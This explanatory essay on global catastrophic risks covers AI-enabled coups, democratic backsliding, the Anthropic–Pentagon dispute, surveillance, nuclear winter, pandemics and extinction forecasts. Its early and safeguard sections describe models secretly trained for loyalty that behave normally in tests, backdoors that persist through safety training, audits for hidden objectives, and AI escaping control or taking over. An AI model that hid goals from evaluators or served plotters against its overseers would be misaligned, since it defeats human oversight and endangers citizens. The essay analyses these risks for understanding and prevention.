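The head of an AI company, or a few of its engineers, could also train a model to be secretly loyal to them. It would behave normally in tests and act on its loyalty only after an army depended on it. If the company used the model to help build later versions, the loyalty could pass to them.

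Some experimental evidence supports part of this. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But reacting to a date is far simpler than working for months to help someone seize power without being caught.

Finally, a few people could keep the strongest AI for themselves. If it surpassed the best human experts at hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design, they could gain a large advantage before outsiders knew what it could do. Withholding a dangerous model from the public makes it harder to misuse, but also gives an advantage to the few people with access. How much they could do with that advantage depends on how far ahead they are. If several companies are only months apart, as the leading ones are now,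 the plotters would have to act very quickly.

All of this assumes that the AI keeps obeying the plotters. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power when they could not easily use people to control it. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one would expose everybody to the danger of an AI takeover as well as a coup.

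### How strong democratic checks are now

A coup is easier where courts, legislatures and the press are already weak. The best-known attempt to measure this weakness comes from V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg. Over 4,200 scholars and other experts rate things such as how far a government respects its courts. A statistical model combines their ratings and adjusts for some experts being stricter than others. The resulting Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections, civil liberties and limits on executive power.

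According to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the world had 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Autocracies were home to 74 per cent of the world's people, up from 50 per cent in 2005. Forty-four countries were becoming less democratic and 18 more democratic.

The size of the decline depends on how countries are weighted. If every country counts equally, democracy is back to its 1995 level, 10 per cent below its peak in 2012. If countries count by population, it is back to its 1978 level, 30 per cent below its peak in 2003. V-Dem classifies India, which has nearly 18 per cent of the world's people, as an autocracy, though many Indians would dispute this. Counting it as a democracy would reduce the share of people living in autocracies from 74 to about 56 per cent.

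For the first time in over 50 years, V-Dem also no longer classifies the United States as a liberal democracy. Its score for Congress's ability to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025, to the lowest level in more than a century. Its election scores remained stable.

Critics doubt that experts' ratings are a good guide to the state of democracy. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) looked at more objective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. They suggested experts might have become more pessimistic. Knutsen and colleagues (2024), a group that included V-Dem researchers, replied that a government can weaken courts and newspapers without changing such indicators, and found little sign of growing pessimism among the experts. According to Re: Russia, V-Dem's founding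 director, Staffan Lindberg, says the present decline is much slower than those of the twentieth century and usually less violent.

V-Dem measures gradual decline, which is different from a coup. But the legislature is the body most likely to ask who controls a government's AI, so the American figure is relevant if it is roughly right.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, were in a dispute over who sets the limits on military AI. The department had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 it asked the company to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District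 Court for the Northern District of California describes what followed, mostly from undisputed facts.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also said that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a measure Congress had designed to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply.

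Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

The government mainly argued that a company should not decide how a country fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either restriction. The department's spokesman denied that the department wanted mass surveillance or weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, argued that those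 most accountable to the public should define the terms of war, not "profit-seeking corporations".

That is a strong argument against letting a private company veto an operation already under way. But "all lawful uses" protects citizens only as well as the law does, and Amodei argued that the law had fallen behind.

Two courts then ruled differently under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Anthropic had also shown that it could not alter or shut down a model once the department was using it. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement, which seems inconsistent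 with suspecting Anthropic of sabotage.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has overturned rulings of this kind before.

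Neither ruling decides who should limit military AI. Judge Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked, and it was already testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). By September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work away from Anthropic (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic's restrictions were also only promises in a contract, and the company could not see whether the department kept them. One company's refusal is therefore a weak safeguard, much as one officer's refusal does little if the next officer obeys.

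Each side's worry resembles a danger that Davidson and colleagues describe, though nothing in these rulings suggests that anyone was planning a coup. Anthropic did not want its AI to take over decisions about killing and surveillance from people, and the department feared that a supplier might secretly control the AI its forces relied on. Congress could address both worries by setting limits for the department and all its suppliers, along with rules for inspecting the models. It has not done so, and if V-Dem is right, it has become a weaker check on the president as these issues have become urgent.

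### Whether dictatorships are more dangerous

A government that nobody can contradict may fail to notice its own mistakes. The economist Amartya Sen observed in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine, because elections and a free press force a government to respond. In China, a famine killed tens of millions between 1959 and 1961, while local officials reported false harvest figures and few people dared to correct them. The Soviet Union's secrecy about Sverdlovsk similarly protected a weapons programme.

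The race can also cause democracy to break down if a secret superintelligence project escapes the usual checks, as Katzke and Futerman fear.

Democracies built the first atomic bombs, and one of them used two on cities. The usual democratic checks barely operated. Seventy Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition in July 1945 asking President Truman to give Japan a chance to surrender before using the bomb, but it did not reach him in time. Secrecy only partly explains this. Voters might well have allowed the bombings, since 85 per cent of Americans approved of them in a Gallup poll that August. An American president can still order a nuclear attack without the consent of Congress or the courts.

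Some dictatorships have been cautious with nuclear weapons. China tested its first bomb in 1964, promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades kept at most a few hundred warheads while the superpowers built tens of thousands. Nikita Khrushchev withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962 rather than risk a war. But China's government had recently presided over the famine, and Khrushchev had caused the crisis by placing the missiles in Cuba.

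Jessica Weeks's *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) offers a way to reconcile these cases. Weeks found that dictators who answer to a civilian party leadership start conflicts about as rarely as democratic leaders do. Dictators without such a group to fear start more conflicts, and those with the most personal power also tend to lose more of them. Her evidence concerns conventional conflicts, and regimes differ in many other ways. Still, it suggests that the risk of conflict depends on whether somebody can remove or overrule the leader. Some dictatorships have that check, and a democracy's secret programmes can lack it. A ruler whose power rested on obedient machines would not need a party, army or civil service, and so would have less reason than any past dictator to listen to them.

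### How long a dictatorship could last

A dictatorship is an existential catastrophe only if it covers most of the world and practically never ends. The economist Bryan Caplan considered this possibility in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) and observed that totalitarian governments rarely fall to popular revolt. Nazi Germany lost a war, and the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died because their successors did not want to rule the same way. People in both countries could also compare their lives with life in richer and freer ones.

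Caplan feared that technology and politics could remove these weaknesses. Longer lives would postpone the succession, surveillance would expose doubters within the elite, and a world government would leave no freer country for comparison. His rough guess was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years.

AI might solve a ruler's succession problem more completely than a longer life would. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could preserve a ruler's goals exactly, protect them with backup copies, and run institutions that pursue them for millions of years. Unlike people, who forget, die and change their minds, a digital copy can stay the same as long as somebody or something maintains it.

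That would require a very stable regime. A regime with a 1 per cent chance of falling each year has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, but only a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, its annual risk would have to be below 0.07 per cent, or about one in 1,400. No government has yet shown anything like that stability; communist rule in Russia, for example, lasted 74 years. The case for permanence therefore depends on what AI might do in future.

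A coup in one country would also leave other countries free, unless the coup's leaders controlled AI powerful enough to dominate the world. Without that advantage, they would have foreign rivals and might lose a war, as Nazi Germany did. An AI-enabled coup is therefore most likely to be permanent if the country where it happens has already won the race for superintelligence.

### Watching everyone

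Fear of weapons of mass destruction could lead a democracy to give up its freedoms. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers how a society could survive if almost anybody could make a weapon able to destroy a city. Deterrence would not stop people who are willing to die, so the police would have to detect nearly every attempt before it succeeded. He illustrates this with a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck fitted with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and alerts an official if it detects something suspicious.

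Bostrom's argument applies only if such weapons become possible, and he does not propose building this system now. One objection is that a tyrant could use it to find every opponent before any two of them could organise. Bostrom accepts this, and writes that preparing "turnkey totalitarianism" carries a risk even if nobody intends to use the system that way.

He suggests reducing the risk by requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the system and by letting officials see only the information they need. These safeguards would help against a corrupt official, but much less against a government that had already taken over the independent bodies, as governments do when a democracy breaks down.

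The system would also make mistakes. If it falsely accused each person only once a century, a world of 8 billion people would still have 80 million false alarms a year, or more than 200,000 a day. Officials could not investigate that many carefully, so they would probably let software decide most cases.

Bostrom's threshold for devastation makes the trade-off harder to justify, because humanity would probably recover from a disaster of that size, whereas a worldwide tyranny with perfect surveillance might never end. A defender of the trade-off might answer that if anybody could destroy a city, repeated attacks would prevent recovery. That answer is strongest for weapons far easier to make than any that exist. Aum Shinrikyo's failures suggest that destroying a city is not yet within anybody's reach, and narrower measures such as DNA screening restrict dangerous materials without recording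 everybody's life.

Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at the University of Cambridge, thinks this kind of proposal would put the wrong people under surveillance. *Democratising Risk* (2021), which he wrote with Carla Zoe Cremer, criticised researchers on existential risk for considering such drastic measures while representing so few of the people who would have to live with them. Kemp argues that a small number of governments, armed forces and companies produce most of the danger, through nuclear arsenals, fossil fuels and the race to build AI. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), he therefore proposes giving ordinary citizens control over powerful institutions, through assemblies and juries chosen by lot. He doubts that such a jury would have let oil companies hide what they knew about climate change.

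A jury has some advantages here because its members do not profit from the technology, do not need to win an election, and bear the same risks as everybody else. Ireland asked an assembly of randomly chosen citizens to consider its abortion law before the 2018 referendum, which shows that people without expertise can deal with a difficult question if they have time and information.

Dangerous technology is a harder case, since a jury would need access to secrets and might have only weeks to decide. A jury also could not restrain a foreign rival, so a government could argue that it was helping the other side. Nor would citizens necessarily choose restraint. The public approved of the atomic bombings, although pollsters asked people after a victory, and a jury would hear evidence before deciding.

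Kemp worries mainly about governments and big companies, while Bostrom worries mainly about terrorists. Citizens' juries could restrain a reckless laboratory or ministry but would not find a terrorist working in secret. Surveillance might, though it would also give the ministry more power. Governments and big companies currently have the largest weapons programmes and the most powerful AI, which favours Kemp's priorities. Bostrom's case would be stronger if weapons became cheap and easy to make.

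### Safeguards against a coup

Davidson and colleagues want to make refusal possible again. Developers would train AI systems not to help with a coup, and governments would require military AI to obey the law rather than a particular person. No individual would be able to direct enough automated forces to seize power alone. A legislature would have to write such rules carefully, because plotters often claim to be acting legally, as Yoon did when he said he was using his constitutional powers.

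They also recommend auditing models for secret loyalties, and some evidence suggests that audits can work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer does, failed. An army that buys AI without such access would therefore struggle to check it. Real plotters would also hide their work more carefully than researchers setting a test, and might control what the auditors saw.

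Buying from several suppliers would limit the damage if an audit missed something. Suppose each supplier had a 10 per cent chance of building in a secret loyalty. If an army divided its forces among three independent suppliers, and a coup needed the systems of at least two, the risk would fall from 10 per cent with a single supplier to 2.8 per cent or less. This protection would be lost if the suppliers copied one another's models. It also wouldn't stop a president who openly commanded all three systems, so the legal limits matter too.

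Sharing access to the strongest models would make it harder for one group to gain a decisive lead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. But wider access could also help people make biological weapons. A reasonable compromise would be to give courts, legislatures and outside auditors access to models that the public cannot yet use, so that they can check the government with tools no weaker than its own.

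The paper also argues that some agreements to share power are feasible only before AI begins to advance very rapidly. A president, an opposition leader and a chief executive might all accept limits on their power today because none of them can be sure who will control the strongest AI systems in ten years. Once someone controls those systems, that person will have much less reason to accept limits.

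## Which pathways experts consider most dangerous

Which pathway is most dangerous may depend on whether the concern is global catastrophe or human extinction. In 2022, a group of skilled forecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of the world's people by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

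In 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether AI could wipe out humanity if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by examining scenarios involving nuclear war, disease and climate change. They did not ask whether an AI would want to kill people, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

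Nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone, even if an AI fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. People are too numerous and scattered for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland.

The team judged disease a plausible extinction threat, but not ordinary global warming, because people could move towards the poles. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, could make the planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to organise production of these gases without international monitors noticing.

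In all three cases, the AI would have to aim to cause human extinction, control the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps without intending to. He still opposes halting AI development, because people value its likely benefits. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases and improve disease surveillance, which would help protect people from these threats whether or not AI caused them.

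The hypothesis did worse than the researchers expected, since two of the three threats could in principle cause extinction. But the fourth condition is very hard to meet, because an AI would need machines that could run power stations and repair factories without people, and nobody has built those. The study's narrow question also excludes a danger that many AI researchers take more seriously, which is that an AI that had escaped human control could leave people alive but permanently deprive them of any say over their future.

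### The dispute over nuclear winter

In the worst forecasts for a nuclear war, most of the victims starve. Burning cities and oil facilities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, above the rain that would normally wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years, causing harvests to fail.

Scientists disagree about how bad a nuclear winter would be, and *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews the evidence. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. A team led by Jon Reisner of Los Alamos National Laboratory expected much less soot to reach the upper atmosphere, and therefore a milder winter.

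Much of the dispute is about how cities would burn. Reisner's team simulated a burning suburb of Atlanta, and critics replied that a dense South Asian city would contain more fuel and burn more fiercely. Researchers can't test this on a real city. Famine estimates also depend on how people respond, and Xia and colleagues assumed that countries would stop trading food.

Even their worst case would leave well over a billion people alive. ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would severely weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats. This agrees with RAND's finding. Nuclear war is therefore a strong candidate for the worst global catastrophe, though it is unlikely to cause extinction.

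### Whether a disease could kill everyone

A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave about 800,000. Vermeer's team thought a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To reduce the population to 5,000, a disease would have to kill about 99.99994 per cent of people, including those on remote islands and in polar research stations.

No known pandemic has come close to causing human extinction. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population. Diseases that Europeans carried to the Americas killed about 90 per cent of the indigenous population, according to an estimate that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, but even there people survived. He knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of extinction.

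Engineered diseases might be worse. Vermeer's team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably approach complete lethality. But people would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, and an attacker would have to infect the isolated communities or kill them in some other way. The collapse of food, water and power supplies could kill many more people, but not everyone. Isolation might offer much less protection against mirror bacteria, which might persist in soil and attack crops.

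### The forecasts

The best-known estimates come from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). They are one philosopher's judgements and cover any existential catastrophe in the following hundred years, not only extinction.

The most systematic attempt to gather expert forecasts of these risks was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They debated in teams for four months and could earn money for persuasive arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the main results. In the tournament, "catastrophe" meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people remaining.

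*Some global catastrophic risk estimates* lists forecasts from September 2023 by users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, who used a similar definition of catastrophe. In these forecasts, near extinction meant that at least 95 per cent of people died. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters in 2024 about nuclear weapons alone.

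| Who and when | What they forecast | AI | Engineered pathogens | Nuclear war | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 3% | 0.1% | 17% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 3% | 8% | 20% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% | 0.8% | 4% | 9% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1% | 0.55% | 6% |
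| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 1% |
| Metaculus users, 2023 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 6.2% | 1.5% | 2.9% | – |
| Metaculus users, 2023 | Near extinction by 2100 | 3.4% | 0.07% | 0.06% | – |
| Nuclear experts, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | – | – | 5% | – |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | – | – | 1% | – |

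The tournament figures are medians, and the experts' figure for each cause comes from specialists in that field. AI ranks first in every row about extinction or existential catastrophe. The groups disagree about which danger is most likely to cause a lesser catastrophe, and the superforecasters rank nuclear war above AI.

Dividing each group's extinction figures by its catastrophe figures gives a rough idea of how often it expected a catastrophe to end in extinction. The superforecasters expected this of about one AI catastrophe in six and one nuclear catastrophe in 54. The groups differ most over engineered pathogens. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the experts thought a catastrophe from these pathogens about four times as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction a hundred times as likely. The groups therefore disagreed far more about whether a disease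 could kill nearly everyone than about whether a terrible epidemic would happen.

Even the superforecasters considered human activity much more dangerous than nature. They put the chance of human extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1 per cent. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long humans and their close relatives have survived, that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year, or less than about 0.01 per cent per century.

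The tournament's figures exclude any AI takeover that leaves most people alive, and they also exclude permanent dictatorship. Ord's figures include both, which is one reason they are higher. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from a takeover by AI. The tournament's extinction questions cover either kind of takeover only if nearly everyone dies.

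### What has changed since

The tournament's forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then, AI has advanced much faster than most of them expected, scientists have warned about mirror bacteria, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons has expired. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, but did not publish new figures.

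A newer study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), shows how quickly such forecasts can become outdated. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problems. Over ten years, that would raise the chance from 3 per cent to 14 per cent. Most experts did not expect AI to do this well until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by spring 2025.

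The experts also thought that safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders could bring the yearly risk back down to about 0.4 per cent. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be far smaller than the catastrophes considered in the tournament.

Many AI researchers take the risk of extinction seriously, though their concern does not show how large the risk is. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question's wording, put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more.

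### Why experts and superforecasters disagree

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument barely changed anyone's mind. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

The superforecasters and the AI experts disagreed partly about how powerful AI would become. When the organisers asked the superforecasters to suppose that AI as capable as people would exist by 2070, their median estimate of extinction from AI more than quadrupled, to 1 per cent. That was still only a third of the AI experts' estimate, which didn't depend on that assumption, so the groups also disagreed about what powerful AI would do. Some sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, and that an AI would gain little from hunting down people in remote places.

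Participants' general outlook seems to have affected their estimates too. Those who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear war, though these dangers have little technical evidence in common. The experts were also not a neutral sample, since about 42 per cent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been the most worried. But their worry does not prove bias, because people who think a technology is dangerous have a good reason to study it.

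In spring 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25 per cent and the sceptics put it at 0.1 per cent, a 250-fold difference (Lohn 2026, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*). After weeks of discussion, the medians were 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent.

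The groups were much closer on a broader question that covered a longer period. The median sceptic gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity within a thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40 per cent. Severe harm included extinction, large falls in population and very low well-being. Much of their dispute was therefore about timing, so faster progress should worry the sceptics more, unless they also expect people to adapt faster.

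### How the forecasters have fared

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance by then, and the experts 8.6 per cent. On four questions about AI test results, including this one, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

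The experts forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters but green technology worse, so their record on AI may not mean they are also closer to the truth about extinction. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts may simply have expected fast change everywhere, which was right for AI but wrong for carbon capture.

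Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute found no link between how accurate people had been and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was. The record is therefore a reason to distrust forecasts of slow AI progress, but it doesn't show whose estimate of extinction risk is right.

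### Why adding up separate risks misleads

Most forecasts treat each danger separately, but a technology race could make several of them more likely at once. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of an intense race, and that a great-power war and an engineered pandemic each have a 20 per cent chance if it happens and a 2 per cent chance if it doesn't. Suppose also that either disaster alone would have a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity, but both together would have a 50 per cent chance, because a war would destroy the hospitals, factories and cooperation needed to stop the disease.

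| Chance of | With a race | Without a race | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one disaster | 36% | 4% | 20% |
| Both disasters | 4% | 0.04% | 2% |
| Extinction | 2.3% | 0.06% | 1.2% |

A specialist on war and a specialist on disease would each correctly estimate an 11 per cent chance of the disaster they study. The sum, 22 per cent, slightly overstates the chance of at least one disaster because it counts cases with both twice. If each specialist also assumed that the other disaster would not happen, their estimates of the chance of extinction would add up to only 0.22 per cent, less than a fifth of the true figure. Neither specialist could tell from their own estimate that preventing the race would reduce the chance of extinction by about 95 per cent.

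The result depends heavily on the assumption that the two disasters together are fifty times as deadly as one. If they were no deadlier together than one alone, adding the estimates would slightly overstate the danger. Nobody knows the real number, but ÓhÉigeartaigh likewise thinks extinction from disease is most plausible when pathogens combine with other factors.

The same problem may appear in the tournament figures. The superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, pathogens and nuclear war add up to less than half of their 1 per cent estimate for all causes. The rest might come from combinations of these dangers or from others not on the list. The gap might also be statistical, since the medians for separate causes do not have to add up to the median for all causes.

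Ord allowed for interactions by treating great-power war as a risk factor. He thought it added more than one percentage point to the total risk over a century, because countries at war would take more chances with other technologies and cooperate less. That is over ten times his estimate for nuclear war itself. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that lists of single causes also tend to leave out second-order effects, such as political breakdown after AI has caused mass unemployment.

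### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) offers a framework for thinking about such combinations without assigning each a probability. It treats risk as the product of threat (who might do harm and what they are able to do), vulnerability (the weaknesses that let them succeed) and consequence (the damage that follows). The Future of Life Institute funded the work, which included workshops attended by more than 300 people.

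The three factors multiply, so halving each would reduce the risk to an eighth. People can therefore also reduce a danger without removing its source. Vaccination made polio much less dangerous although the virus still exists, and Cold War hotlines made governments less likely to misread each other even while those governments kept their missiles.

The Federation warns against taking the equation literally. Attackers adapt to defences, so reducing one vulnerability may lead them to exploit another. The categories can also overlap with advanced AI, because poor oversight of a system is a vulnerability that could make the system itself a threat.

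Its worst cases are meant to test how well institutions would cope, and it does not rank them by probability:

- In biology, AI speeds up the design and spread of pathogens until detection and treatment cannot keep up. Laboratory work and access to materials remain serious obstacles.
- A small group uses AI to plan an attack with a radiological weapon or on a nuclear plant, or a government misreads an AI warning during a nuclear crisis. The Federation thinks AI is unlikely to let such a group build an advanced nuclear weapon in the near term.
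- Hackers use AI to attack power grids, banks, transport and hospitals together, so that each failure makes the others worse. The victims may not know who did it.
- False reports made with AI spread during a crisis and lead officials to retaliate for something that did not happen.
- People lose control of AI, either suddenly after it has automated its own development, or gradually as they hand over more decisions to systems they no longer understand.

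The Federation calls cyberattacks perhaps the most immediate route to a worst case. In 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread far beyond its original target and caused more than $10 billion in damage. But it is hard to see how a cyberattack alone could cause extinction. The Federation discusses existential harm mainly in connection with loss of control, and says current systems do not appear to have all the abilities this would require.

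The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) concludes that AI will mostly speed up existing dangers and make them harder to contain. Researchers at RAND describe six ways AI could cause a major war but think it is unlikely to cause one directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises and nuclear weapons discourage aggression.

### Whether the probabilities mean anything

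Some critics think nobody should base policy on these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with better-understood dangers. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. There are no earlier cases of extinction caused by AI, and no comparable theory for predicting it. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and expressing it as a percentage can make it look more precise than it is.

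*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can list all the harmful things AI might do, so there is no complete set of outcomes to which anyone could assign probabilities. It recommends systematically constructing detailed scenarios of harm. AI researchers also differ in what they mean by "p(doom)", their probability of an AI catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some mean literal extinction, while others include lesser disasters.

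Small changes in wording can greatly change people's estimates. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for the chance of extinction, the median answer was 5 per cent if they asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million if they asked for odds and gave examples of rare events. Experts are probably less suggestible, but they saw earlier estimates for AI in the tournament's background material, and several of those were 5 per cent. This may have drawn their answers towards that figure, so the agreement between forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks.

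These objections apply to low estimates as much as to high ones. A sceptic who gives AI a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe has no better statistics than someone who says 25 per cent. Governments cannot avoid judging the risk either, since a decision to leave AI unregulated also depends on how dangerous they think it is.

Lohn suggests assessing the evidence for a catastrophe separately from the evidence against one. He compares the problem to a die with three hidden sides and three visible ones, of which one has a star and two are blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, but it could be as high as four in six if all the hidden sides have stars. Someone who had to give a single number might say one in three, which would conceal how little they knew.

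A 25 per cent estimate for an AI catastrophe could come from someone with plenty of evidence, a quarter of it pointing towards catastrophe, or from someone with almost no evidence either way. The first person thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, while the second has hardly any grounds for ruling one out.

There is strong evidence that a large nuclear war could kill a huge number of people, and fairly good evidence that it would not kill everyone. An engineered pathogen would have to reach isolated communities to cause extinction, which is evidence that it would not, though weaker evidence for an organism that could live in soil. There is little direct evidence either way about superintelligence because nobody has built it. The experts who rank AI as the greatest threat to humanity's survival may be right, but their ranking partly reflects the lack of evidence to rule out extinction.
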